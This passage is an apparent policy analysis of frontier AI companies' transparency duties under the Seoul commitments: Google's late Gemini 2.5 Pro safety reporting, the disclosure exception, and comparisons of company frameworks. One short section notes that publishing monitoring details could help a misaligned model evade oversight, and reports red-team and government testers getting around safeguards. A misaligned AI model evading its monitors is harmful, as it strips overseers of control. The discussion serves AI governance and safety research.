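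Google then answered some of the questions it had left open since April. A spokesperson told TIME that the company had shared the model with UK AISI and a group of outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But UK AISI received the model only after its release on 25 March. TIME gives no dates for when the outside experts received it.

### The "experimental" label

On 3 April (day 9), Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no model card at launch because the release was "experimental". According to TIME, Doshi described such releases as limited rollouts that let Google collect feedback and improve a model before its production launch, when Google would publish a model card. Doshi added that Google had already run safety tests.

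The rollout was fairly broad. Days earlier, Google had offered the model to all of its free users, numbering in the hundreds of millions, and had written on X that it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap". The letter's signatories argued that a model has been deployed "in every meaningful sense" once anyone on the internet can use it. This is the common-sense reading, and the Seoul text contains no definition that contradicts it.

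The transparency duty applies whether or not a model is deployed, because paragraph I covers risk assessment "across the AI lifecycle". Labelling a model experimental might justify a shorter or provisional report, but it does not remove the duty.

The model card also weakens Google's explanation. Google took its benchmark scores for the Preview card from the experimental version of 25 March, and PauseAI describes the two versions as essentially the same model. Google could have published the same scores, limitations and intended uses three weeks earlier under the heading "Experimental".

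The practice can also leave a model without any card. *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of its published cards, has none for Gemini 2.0 Pro. According to a footnote, this is because Google released it "as an experimental model only".

### Judging the case duty by duty

The evidence against Google is weakest on paragraph I, which requires an assessment before deployment. Google says it tested the model before release, and nobody has shown otherwise. It is less clear whether the tests for severe risks were complete by 25 March. The spokesperson's 2 April statement mentioned development and assurance evaluations, which the model card lists separately from the evaluations under the Frontier Safety Framework. According to the card, all of these took place "prior to release", but Google wrote it for the Preview version, so "release" could refer to 16 April.

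UK AISI's late access does not prove a breach of paragraph I either. Companies agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and Britain is not Google's home government. However, the signatories affirmed external red-teaming as a best practice, and an evaluator who receives a model after its public release cannot influence the decision to release it. PauseAI accuses Google only of violating the "spirit" of paragraph I, and the evidence does not support a stronger accusation.

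Google's record on reporting capabilities, limitations and uses is mixed. It announced the model's capabilities immediately. It described the limitations 22 days later in general terms, such as a tendency to hallucinate and weaknesses in causal and counterfactual reasoning. The promise also covers inappropriate uses, but Google's card lists only four kinds of application that suit the model and none that do not, which is a small but clear shortfall.

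Paragraph VII covers the missing safety results. For 22 days the public had only Google's assurances about how it had applied its framework to this model, and for 34 days the public had no test results. On 28 April Google reported specific tests and its conclusions from them, so the main complaint is that it reported them late.

Google's clearest failure was under paragraph VIII. PauseAI calls it an explicit violation because Google did not say whether governments had taken part in testing, even when journalists asked. The companies had promised an explanation, not replies to the press, so declining to answer Fortune was not in itself a breach, but Google's own documents lacked the explanation too.

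In paragraph VIII, companies promised to explain "how" external actors are involved, and governments are the first example it gives of such actors. A mention of third-party testers shows that outsiders were involved, but not what they examined, when they did it, or whether any government was among them. Google's best defence would be that the paragraph allows one general explanation for all models and does not mention names. That might excuse the testers' anonymity, but not the failure to explain how they were involved. Google gave a fuller account on day 157, but in a statement to a magazine, not in the model card.

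### Whether the missing deadline excuses the delay

Because the Seoul text sets no date for release reports, Google can argue that it kept its reporting promises once it had published, whether that took one day or thirty-four. There are also practical arguments for some leeway. A strict same-day rule could push evaluators to rush their work, and the day of release may not be the moment of greatest risk, because companies use their models internally before the public does.

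One reply is that the purpose of a report implies when it is due. People need to know about a model's risks when they can start using it, and most would understand a promise to report on a model as a promise to do so by then. A company that wanted an extra month could have asked for it when the commitments were drafted, or published its own timetable afterwards.

A second reply has more support in the text, which lists the promise to report among the "current best practices" that the companies affirmed. It is therefore reasonable to look at what good practice was in March 2025. Transformer contrasted Google with Anthropic, OpenAI and "even Meta", which published system cards with their new models. This was common enough that Google knew what people expected, although OpenAI had failed to do it weeks earlier.

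A report's timing is also evidence of whether the model was assessed before release. A company that assessed a model before deploying it should have most of the material for a report on release day. If the report takes another month, outsiders will wonder whether the assessment was finished before release, and they cannot find out. This is a good reason to want prompt reports, though slow editing can also delay a report.

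Google therefore broke no deadline, although some newer laws do set one. It did fall short of a best practice it had affirmed. Anyone repeating the charge in public can accurately say that Google published its safety results 34 days after release, but not "34 days late", because the parties never agreed on a due date.

Google rejected the accusation twice. In April, a spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". In August, a spokesperson told TIME, "We're fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments." The spokesperson added that UK AISI and other testers check Google's models, including Gemini 2.5, as part of the company's development process.

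That last claim is hard to reconcile with UK AISI receiving the model after its release. Google could answer that development continued while the model was experimental, so UK AISI was involved before the final version. On that reading, millions of people were using the model before a government evaluator saw it, and Google counted the later check as part of development.

### Whether Google invoked the exception

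Google did not rely on the exception in any of its reported statements. It said at different times that a report was forthcoming, that the release was experimental, that it would publish fuller reports "once per model family", and that it was keeping its commitments.

 The journalists at Fortune had quoted the exception in their April article, so Google had an obvious opportunity to use it.

A company can rely on the exception without announcing it, so this silence is not conclusive. Google's later conduct is better evidence. It published the test results on day 34 and named three evaluators on day 157, so it is difficult to argue that either was too sensitive to disclose in March. The exception does not cover paragraph VIII in any case, and whether evaluators' names can be commercially sensitive at all is a separate question. Google said the report was late because of how it schedules its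 releases.

That schedule also has drawbacks. Bankston took the phrase about model families to mean that Google might stop publishing separate results for versions it had adapted to tasks such as coding or cybersecurity. Kahn and Nolan reported Bankston's warning that such versions can behave very differently from the original model.

### Other late or thin reports in 2025

OpenAI said it had rigorously tested Deep Research, a tool it released in February 2025, but it published its first safety report on the tool 22 days after the release, according to TIME. The delay was as long as Google's. In the meantime, OpenAI gave the newsletter Transformer some information about its safety testing on request, whereas Google had not answered Transformer's questions about Gemini 2.5 Pro by the time the newsletter went out.

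The complaint about Meta's Llama 4 was that its safety report lacked detail. Meta had published the report by 9 April 2025, and Kahn and Nolan found it similar in length and detail to Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A thin report is arguably worse for a model with downloadable weights. If later tests reveal a problem, Google can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but Meta cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

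xAI's Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and TIME reported on 29 August that the company had yet to release any safety report for it. That would be a delay of at least 29 days. xAI puts dates on its model cards, so anyone who wants to repeat this charge should first compare it with the company's own document.

Neither Fortune nor TIME reports that OpenAI, Meta or xAI cited the exception in these cases. Counting late and thin reports therefore does not measure use of the exception.

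### Google and xAI in 2026

Google has published its model cards sooner after release since Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind dates its cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro 18 November 2025 and 19 February 2026, the days the models came out. The index of model cards gives the date of each card's latest update, so archived copies are more reliable for measuring the delay between a model's release and its first card. For example, the index lists Gemini 2.5 Pro under 27 June 2025, 94 days after its release, and the first card, from 16 April, is no longer shown.

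Google also named outside evaluators on the day it released Gemini 3. In its launch post of 18 November 2025, it wrote that it had given UK AISI early access, which it had not done with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had obtained independent assessments from Apollo, Vaultis, Dreadnode and others. A commenter on the newsletter thezvi still complained that the external testers in the Gemini 3 model card were anonymous, so it is worth checking the launch post as well as the card. On 11 December, Google DeepMind (2025) repeated the three names, which Google had also given TIME in August, but the words "and more" after them mean the list is incomplete.

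Google released Gemini 4 Argon in two steps in autumn 2026. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported the same day that Google was giving it only to a limited group for the time being. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced that everyone could use it. Google's index gives the same date for the model card, and Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced the company's approach to the model's safety and security in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* two hours after the announcement.

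The delay was zero days if deployment begins when the public gets access, as the parliamentarians define it, and up to 13 days if it begins with the limited release. The longer count seems harsh, because Google restricted this release to keep a powerful model from the public, whereas in March 2025 it gave a model to everyone under an experimental label. Both dates are still worth recording.

The reporting is also far more extensive than in 2025. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than 90 pages, while the document Google added to the Gemini 2.5 Pro card had 17. It compares the model with Google's thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also covers safeguards, how well they resist users who try to get around them, and whether the model could tell it was being tested.

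The report has a general section on outside testing, plus one each on outside testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. A reader can look in these four sections for the evaluators' names, the dates of their access and their findings. The section that compares loss-of-control risks with the thresholds has no matching heading for outside testing. Headings alone do not satisfy paragraph VIII, but these connect the outside testing to particular risks, which the single mention in April 2025 did not.

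xAI now reports on more risks than its earlier framework covered. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, the company tests for malicious use and loss of control, and separately for dangerous capabilities in weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. The passage that introduces these tests describes only xAI's own assessments, so a reader checking paragraph VIII has to search the rest of the card for any outsider. To work out the delay, the reader should count from the day when users could first try Grok 4.20, including any public beta, or the company's choice of label will decide the result.

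## Deciding whether the exception covers something withheld

When a model card omits something that paragraph VII would normally require, the reader has to decide whether the exception covers the omission. Companies seldom say when they are relying on the exception, so the reader has to judge from its wording and the kind of information that is missing.

### What the words cover

The exception begins "except insofar as", which means "except to the extent that". It excuses a company from publishing the harmful part of a disclosure, but the company is still committed to publishing the rest. Computer Weekly interpreted the phrase more broadly in its report on the summit, writing that companies would not have to provide "any information" where disclosure would do disproportionate harm. On that reading, one dangerous paragraph in a test report would justify withholding the whole report, which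 the drafters could have allowed by writing "unless" instead.

The harm must also come from publication itself, because the text refers to what "doing so would" cause. British freedom of information law is a useful comparison because tribunals have been interpreting similar words since the mid-2000s, although it applies to public authorities and not to AI companies. According to *The prejudice test*, by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), disclosure "would" cause harm if the harm is more probable than not, and "would be likely to" cause harm if the risk is real and significant but below 50%.

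Nobody should hold the signatories to a statutory percentage. The risk ground is easier to satisfy than the comparison suggests, because a company only has to show that publication would raise the chance of harm, not that an attack would probably follow. It does need to describe how the published information could lead to the harm.

Embarrassment and the work of writing a report are not among the exception's two grounds. Belfield discusses the reporting burden separately and finds it small, because a company planning a large training run already has the information.

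The text does not define "sensitive commercial information". The ICO describes a commercial interest as the ability to compete in a commercial activity, which fits the Seoul wording well. A training method that rivals could copy is plainly sensitive in this sense. A bad safety result is harder to classify, since it may drive away customers without teaching competitors anything. If lost sales were enough, worse results would give a company a stronger ground for secrecy. The public would also gain more from seeing those results, so the company should rarely be able to show that disclosure is disproportionate, even if the ground applied.

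### Whether a company has to weigh both kinds of harm

The last words of the exception, "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", are the hardest to interpret. They clearly qualify the phrase immediately before them, "divulge sensitive commercial information", but it is uncertain whether they also qualify "increase risk".

Suppose a company finds that its model can help with part of the work of making a biological weapon. Announcing this could raise the risk slightly by attracting malicious users. If proportionality applies only to the commercial ground, that small increase is enough to let the company withhold the finding from the public. If it applies to both grounds, the company has to weigh the increase against what governments, doctors and other developers could do with the warning. It would then probably have to publish the finding but could withhold the details.

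In *Facebook v. Duguid*, a 2021 case about automated telephone calls (available on FindLaw), the US Supreme Court relied on the convention that a modifier after a list of parallel verbs "normally applies to the entire series". "Increase" and "divulge" are parallel verbs, so the convention favours weighing both, but it does not settle the matter. *The doctrine of the last antecedent*, an article in the legal journal Judicature, finds no rule of grammar that decides whether the men in a phrase about "men and women who are tall" must also be tall.

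The history of the exception is better evidence. In its 2023 survey, the UK government advised companies to redact information that exposes vulnerabilities or spreads dangerous capabilities, unless publishing it would reduce the model's risks enough. It attached no such condition to commercial secrets. If the proportionality test in the Seoul commitments applies only to commercial secrets, the same government announced the reverse approach seven months later. That would have been a strange change to make without comment, so the better reading is that a company has to weigh both kinds of information against the societal benefit of disclosure.

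Belfield does not resolve the ambiguity. The paper explains proportionality as weighing commercial sensitivity against public benefit. Where full publication could increase risk, it recommends giving the full information to trusted actors and limited information to the public.

The two readings may be closer in practice than they look. Publication can also lower risk by helping outsiders find mistakes or prepare defences. A disclosure that helps attackers slightly and defenders a great deal does not increase risk overall, so even a company that prefers the narrower reading has to weigh these effects against each other.

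The default is publication, so a company should publish when the harm and the benefit are about equal. British law has the same default. According to *The public interest test*, another ICO guide, an authority may withhold information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The commitments' word, "disproportionate", is arguably stricter about withholding, since a harm slightly greater than the benefit is hardly disproportionate to it.

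### An ordered test

The Seoul text prescribes no procedure, but its wording implies one, and the early steps resemble those the ICO sets for public authorities.

1. Name the item as narrowly as possible, for example "the text of the test questions" and not "the biology evaluation".
2. Name the ground, which has to be increased risk or sensitive commercial information.
3. Estimate the harm. Ask who would use the information, what they would do with it, and how much of it they could already find elsewhere.
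4. Estimate the public benefit. Ask who would act differently if they knew.
5. Look for a partial disclosure, such as a summary, a range, a redacted version or a later publication date, and weigh again whatever is left.
6. Pass the remainder to a trusted actor.

A company can answer all of these questions precisely. An outsider often knows only what kind of information is missing, but that is enough to rule out some excuses and ask the company about the others. Occasionally even naming the item would do harm, as it might with an unrepaired security flaw, and the company can then name a broader category.

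The company should have to justify withholding information. The ICO quotes a 2018 tribunal ruling on a request for documents about the sale of an airport. The tribunal said that a hypothetical widget manufacturer could not keep a document secret merely because widget-making is competitive. It would have to show, for instance, that the document revealed a cheap production method its rivals did not know. Likewise, an AI company could not justify withholding a figure merely because AI is a competitive industry, but it might be able to if the figure would reveal how it halved its training costs.

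Claims about misuse need the same scrutiny. A London council once disclosed that it towed away certain kinds of illegally parked vehicles but withheld the detailed criteria, fearing that drivers would park wherever they risked only a fine. According to the ICO, the tribunal found no evidence that drivers would do this. They could already guess their chances of being towed from what the council had published, and full publication might have deterred them. Biological weapons could do far more harm, and a company cannot wait for an attack to prove that disclosure is dangerous. But the tribunal's questions about what people already know and whether disclosure might help prevent the harm apply equally.

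Some companies may worry that the public will misread an alarming score. The ICO rejected a similar argument about a food agency's review of how to cook burgers safely, because the agency could have published an explanation with the information. A developer can include such an explanation in its model card.

Whether the exception covers something can change over time. Bids for a contract are usually less sensitive once somebody has won it. But the ICO also describes a case in which two-year-old information was still sensitive because it revealed how a company allocated its resources. Similarly, a planned release date loses its value to rivals when the model comes out, while a recipe for combining training data may keep its value for years.

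*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of partial disclosure for models that companies use in their own research. A company could publish its computing power as a normalised figure instead of a raw amount, or tell regulators how a new model is related to its public ones shortly before telling everyone else. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) suggests publishing redacted code, which can show how data flows and where a program makes its key decisions without revealing proprietary methods, though it concedes that such redaction is "not always possible or meaningful". If readers can learn nothing from what remains, the company has not made a partial disclosure.

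Sharing with a trusted actor comes last because paragraph VII reserves this option for information that "cannot be shared publicly". Telling a government does not replace publishing anything the company could safely make public.

### Applying the test to Belfield's list

Belfield goes through the information a company could disclose before it trains a model, with the likely objections and benefits. For most of the commercially sensitive items, Belfield concludes that these costs and benefits must be weighed against each other. The last column of the table gives the results of weighing them using the six steps, so those results are not Belfield's.

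| Item | Reason to withhold it | What the public gains | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training dates | Rivals could infer release dates and costs, and try to launch first | Schools, universities and job centres can prepare | Give a broad period beforehand and exact dates after release |
| Training compute (total calculations used) | It hints at cost and performance | Better forecasts of capability, energy use and emissions | Publish a range, or whether the total crosses a regulatory threshold |
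| Datasets | Exclusive data gives a company an advantage | Evidence about likely skills and risks, and about copyright | Publish a general description and withhold the exact sources and mixture |
| Expected capability | It shows rivals what is coming | Time to prepare, and a prediction to check later | Publish whether the company expects the model to approach a threshold |
| Cluster location | It hints at cost and could help an attacker | Better forecasts of capability, and scrutiny of emissions | Publish, unless the company can identify a specific security problem |
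| Security measures | Details could expose weaknesses | Reassurance, and good practice for others to copy | Publish whether they meet the commitments and withhold the details |
| Evaluators engaged | Very little | Evidence that independent people had enough time and access | Publish |

Belfield finds real commercial sensitivity in the first five rows. Competition authorities sometimes treat release dates and cost structures as sensitive, and several of the items would help a rival estimate one or the other. The objection is probably strongest for datasets, because a company may have paid for data that its competitors do not have or even know about.

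Companies may also keep datasets secret for a less respectable reason. Belfield notes the allegation that openness would reveal copyrighted material that companies had scraped and give its owners evidence for lawsuits. A company that withholds a description for this reason is stretching the commercial-sensitivity exception, because it fears being sued rather than competition.

The items are also related through scaling laws, the regular relationships between the resources used in training and the resulting performance. Training time, compute and the amount of data should roughly match the predicted capability. If a company publishes all four figures, outsiders can check whether they are consistent, which makes each one more useful to the public. But if the company withholds one, a rival could work it out from the others. A company may therefore reasonably object to publishing a set of figures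 even if each would be harmless alone.

Belfield is not very worried about cyberattacks on clusters, the large groups of chips on which companies train their models. A cluster that draws a gigawatt would be too big to use economically for anything but a frontier training run, so it will be increasingly obvious where such runs take place. Satellite images can also show gas turbines or a connection to a nearby power station. Details of security measures, however, could show an attacker where to look.

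The evaluators' identities are the easiest case. Belfield thinks companies are unlikely to regard them as commercially sensitive before training, since companies publish the same information in papers and system cards afterwards. Naming an evaluator for one more model would add little or nothing to any risk of hackers targeting it, because only a few organisations do this work.

The best argument for secrecy about evaluators is that the ICO includes supplier lists among its examples of possible business secrets. But the ICO warns that something in such a category is not necessarily a trade secret, and it expects an authority to ask affected suppliers for their views instead of guessing. A company that cites its evaluators' wish for privacy should be able to say that the evaluators requested it. Paragraph VIII, which the exception does not cover, would still apply.

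### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. A company gives its model 200 questions on how to fix failed virology experiments. The company decided before the test that a score below 75% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. The model answers 136 questions correctly, a score of 68%.

The company wants to withhold the whole evaluation because it concerns biological weapons. The first step of the test does not allow this, because the score, the threshold, the number of questions and the text of the questions are separate items.

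A reader needs all three numbers to tell a fairly convincing result from a weak one, and cannot do so from a statement that the model "scored below the threshold". If the 200 questions are independent, the 95% margin of error on a score of 68% is about 1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 200), or 6.5 percentage points. The model's underlying ability on such questions is then plausibly between 61.5% and 74.5%, a range that ends just below the threshold. With only 50 questions, the margin would be about 13 points and the range 55% to 81%, so the same score could come from a model above the threshold.

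The company should publish these numbers because doing so would do little harm. They contain no instructions, and an attacker would learn at most that the model knows a fair amount about virology.

The questions are more dangerous because an attacker could learn from a full set which steps commonly go wrong, and from the model answers how to correct them. Experts could use the questions to judge whether the test resembles real laboratory work, but the company can partly meet that need with a redacted sample.

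McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) show how to do this in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Their reporting standard, developed in consultation with 23 experts, calls for the number of questions, the scores that would indicate or rule out a dangerous capability, and at least one example question. Their model example blacks out the pathogen and the laboratory steps but leaves the structure of the task visible. It also gives the approximate length of the missing passages and the question's difficulty, which is in the 54th percentile. The company could publish one question in that form and give all the questions to a government testing institute, which could confirm in the model card that it had seen the full set.

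The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) leads to a similar division. The Forum would generally publish headline results and a redacted sample question, share detailed methods with trusted networks, and keep private datasets and specific vulnerabilities among those who need them. But it would share information more widely only when there is "high confidence" that this will not create a hazard, whereas paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments has companies publish unless the harm is disproportionate. A company that follows the Forum's brief could therefore withhold things that the commitments require it to publish.

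The difference matters most when results are worrying. Suppose the model had scored 85%. The Forum's brief accepts that researchers may then keep most potentially harmful information private and publish little more than the overall level of risk. It also reports some experts' view that companies should be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. That is sensible because others need to check reassuring claims. But a higher score also gives the public a stronger interest in knowing, and the three numbers would still contain no instructions. The company should publish them and explain why its safeguards are sufficient.

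### The case for having an exception

The risk of misuse is the best reason to allow some secrecy. The UK government's survey warned that publishing detailed techniques for bringing out a model's dangerous capabilities could be harmful, and that such information might motivate people to misuse models as well as help them do it. Without an exception, companies would have to either break their commitment or publish information that could help attackers.

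This justifies secrecy about methods much more than about results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that companies can publish general details about risks without undermining security, especially if other models have already demonstrated the same risks. Companies should disclose specific vulnerabilities more carefully, starting with the people who can fix them.

Disclosure can also weaken security. Charnock and colleagues point out that a description of a company's monitoring system could help outside attackers evade it. It could also help a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, if the model had access to the description. They distinguish between training that shapes a model's behaviour, which a company can usually describe safely, and safeguards that catch particular violations, whose details may be risky to disclose.

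The usual reply is that secret defences are often weak. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* draws on experience in computer security to argue that "security through obscurity" will not work for AI. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers have also found ways around safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, which the companies then strengthened. These are good arguments for letting outsiders test defences, but the companies gave these testers confidential access, so the results support sharing information with trusted actors more clearly than publishing it.

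The argument from competition is weaker, but it has some force. A company has less reason to spend money on a discovery if its rivals can copy it immediately, and companies might not have signed a text that exposed all their trade secrets. Disclosure could also make a race more dangerous. Charnock and colleagues suggest that if a company revealed that it had shifted a large amount of computing power to its own AI research, competitors might feel compelled to speed up theirs. In that case, disclosing a commercial secret would also be a safety concern.

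Even so, companies can often publish something useful without giving away the secret. Anthropic has reported that its Mythos Preview model made its staff four times as productive on average, a figure that does not reveal how they use the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that companies sometimes need to protect trade secrets, but adds that low transparency makes it harder for independent researchers and policymakers to study these systems. The Seoul drafters were right to make companies weigh commercial harm against this public harm.

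### The case against it

The main objection is that each company decides for itself whether the exception covers what it withholds. The company bears the commercial harm of a disclosure, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Even an honest company is therefore likely to overestimate the harm and underestimate the benefit, and a less honest one can use the exception to hide a bad result. Charnock and colleagues, who favour much more disclosure, accept that for now companies will decide what to publish and what to share privately.

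They also partly defend this arrangement, arguing that companies have only weak incentives to mislead because published statements form a record that regulators can use if a claim later proves false. This argument is more convincing for statements than for omissions, since a company that withholds a result has not put a false claim on the record. It also relies on California's disclosure law, not on voluntary promises. Removing the exception would not solve the problem either, because companies would still decide what to publish and outsiders would have no agreed standard to cite against them.

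Another objection is that outsiders cannot weigh withheld information without seeing it. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the same difficulty in trade secret law. Nobody can tell whether code qualifies as a trade secret without examining it, but disclosing it could destroy its protection. Most organisations therefore just assert that their code is secret. Such assertions can be wrong. In one American case, breathalyser software that was supposedly proprietary turned out to consist mainly of general algorithms.

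The best answer is that under paragraph VII a government or another trusted actor should receive the details the public does not, and it could notice if a company was hiding something harmless or alarming. However, it can check only what the company chooses to show it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with outside bodies such as national safety institutes. It also argues that fuller public reporting would bring suggestions for improvement from a wider range of experts, which a single institute cannot replace.

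## How companies reworded the exception in their own frameworks

Employees who write a model card probably consult their company's safety framework more often than the Seoul commitments. Several frameworks have a clause on what the company will publish and what it may leave out. These clauses resemble the Seoul exception, but none that METR quoted in December 2025 includes its proportionality test. Anthropic has since restored a similar test for a limited set of cases.

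The table compares paragraph VII with the clauses of seven signatories. Each row describes only the dated version, and "not stated" means the clause does not address the point. The rows for Meta and xAI rely mainly on paraphrases by the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 compared several frameworks with the EU's code of practice.

| Text | What the company promises to publish | Grounds for withholding | Weighed against public benefit? | Who decides? | Must it mark redactions? |
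|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, paragraph VII (May 2024) | How it carries out paragraphs I–VI | Increased risk; sensitive commercial information | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Scope of testing, capability results, reasons for deployment, some safeguards | "Such as" intellectual property or safety | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
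| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | "Details" of its risk assessments at launch | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft, version 1 (February 2025) | Capabilities, limitations, relevant evaluations, risk rating | Information hazards; commercially sensitive information | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | "Key information" on evaluation and deployment | "Sensitive details" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
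| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | A Risk Report every three to six months | Law, intellectual property, public safety, privacy, and others | Yes, by an outside reviewer in some cases | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Nothing specific; some information may go to governments and other organisations | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
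| Amazon (as quoted in December 2025) | "Information" about safety and security evaluations at launch | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta, version 1.1 (July 2025) | Relevant information in model cards and research papers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI (August 2025) | Framework updates, adherence, benchmark results, internal use of AI, an employee survey | Public safety, national security, intellectual property | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

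### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's clause comes closest to rewriting the exception. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises to publish the scope of OpenAI's testing, the results for each category of risk, the reasons for deploying the model and any other decisive information. For a model beyond the High threshold, it adds information about safeguards. This is more specific than paragraph VII, so it is a useful checklist for reading OpenAI's system cards.

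OpenAI allows itself to publish results and safeguards "redacted or summarized where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". Since this permission covers results and safeguards, it gives OpenAI little excuse for omitting the scope of its testing or its reasons for releasing a model. Intellectual property is also arguably narrower than "sensitive commercial information", because a launch date or a training budget is rarely intellectual property. But "such as" makes both grounds examples, so OpenAI could rely on others without changing the text.

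In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. Its section on model reporting commits the company to publishing "details of these assessments" when a model launches and does not mention redaction. This omission does not cancel the older permission to redact, because OpenAI (2026) announced that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and the new document describes the two frameworks as working together.

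Microsoft promises in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) to publish information about a model's capabilities, limitations, relevant evaluations and risk classification. It will take care to minimise information hazards (information that could help someone do harm) and "to protect commercially sensitive information". Taking care could mean wording a result cautiously or omitting it. Microsoft does not say how sensitive the information has to be.

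Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) says that the documentation for people who deploy its models will include a summary of the evaluation results, the capability assessment and the safeguards. Microsoft suggests, for example, listing tasks that a model reliably fails and would have to complete to earn a high risk rating. An outsider could check such a list, and it would reveal little. But this passage concerns guidance for deployers and does not promise publication, so a critic who wants to rely on the 2025 promise should first check it against the governance section of the 2026 version.

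### Anthropic before and after its rewrite

Anthropic's clause in version 2.2 of its framework was the shortest of those that gave a reason for withholding information. Anthropic said it would release key information about the evaluation and deployment of its models, "not including sensitive details". It defined neither "key" nor "sensitive", so the exception could cover a trade secret, a security flaw or an awkward test result.

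Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, is much fuller. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report, a regular assessment of the risks of its models and of the company's reasons for continuing, and it aims to keep redactions to a minimum. It lists four grounds for redaction:

- legal obligations, including contracts with third parties;
- intellectual property, including "other confidential business information";
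- public safety;
- personal privacy.

The list is not exhaustive and is in some respects wider than the exception. Hardly anyone would object to the privacy ground. The reference to contracts is more troubling, because a company chooses which contracts to sign. If Anthropic agreed with a supplier or an evaluator to keep information confidential, it could then cite that agreement as a reason to redact the information. Under paragraph VII, the agreement would not be enough, and Anthropic would have to show increased risk or disproportionate commercial harm.

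In return, Anthropic accepts a duty that does not appear in the Seoul text. It must disclose the existence of each redaction in its public Risk Reports, and it aims to justify each one briefly, though it warns that many justifications will be "very high-level". Anthropic added the disclosure duty in version 3.4 and wrote in the change log that its previous Risk Report already met the standard. Anthropic also publishes a redacted version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its safety goals, but the section on the roadmap contains no similar promise to disclose redactions.

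Anthropic's framework returns to proportionality in its section on external review. An outside reviewer who has seen the withheld material must carry out a "balancing test", judging whether the company has reasonably weighed its own legitimate interests against the public's interest in openness. This is close to the Seoul test, except that someone other than the company applies it. The reviewer's findings are public, but Anthropic does not commit to restoring a passage if the reviewer disagrees with its removal.

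The review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, which *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, calls "a very high bar". A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, can make that judgment. The trust can also request a review when these conditions are not met. For most redactions, though, no outside review is required.

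### Promises too general to need an exception

Amazon says it will publish "information about the frontier model evaluation for safety and security" in its model documentation. It gives no grounds for withholding anything, but a single paragraph could satisfy this promise, so Amazon can leave out any particular result without needing an exception. The lack of stated grounds therefore doesn't make its approach stricter than OpenAI's.

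Google DeepMind's clause in version 3.0 covers information that the company aims to give governments about certain dangerous models, and adds that the company may consider telling other organisations. It does not promise public reporting. The Google DeepMind website lists version 3.1, from 17 April 2026, as the next update. ConductAtlas, a site that explains company policies to users, also describes the framework's disclosure commitment as a qualified commitment to governments. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, praises several changes but calls the new governance section "thin" and describes external accountability as limited.

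The new version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mentions proportionality, but for a different purpose. It describes proportionality as central to deciding whether a safeguard has reduced a risk enough, "thus balancing safety with innovation". That test determines how much protection a model needs, not whether Google should publish a result.

Meta relied heavily on releasing its models as a form of disclosure. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta expected open release, along with model cards and research papers, to let outsiders assess its models independently. Sixteen days after the date on version 1.1 of Meta's framework, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would be "careful about what we choose to open source". Outsiders cannot examine the weights of a closed model, so the quality of its model card matters more.

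xAI's list is surprisingly broad. In the institute's paraphrase, xAI intends to publish how well it adheres to its framework, how it uses AI internally and what its employees expect from future AI development, as well as benchmark results. But "intends" is weaker than "will", and the company may redact for public safety, national security or intellectual property. xAI has replaced this framework twice since August 2025, so it would be unfair to present the old list as a current promise.

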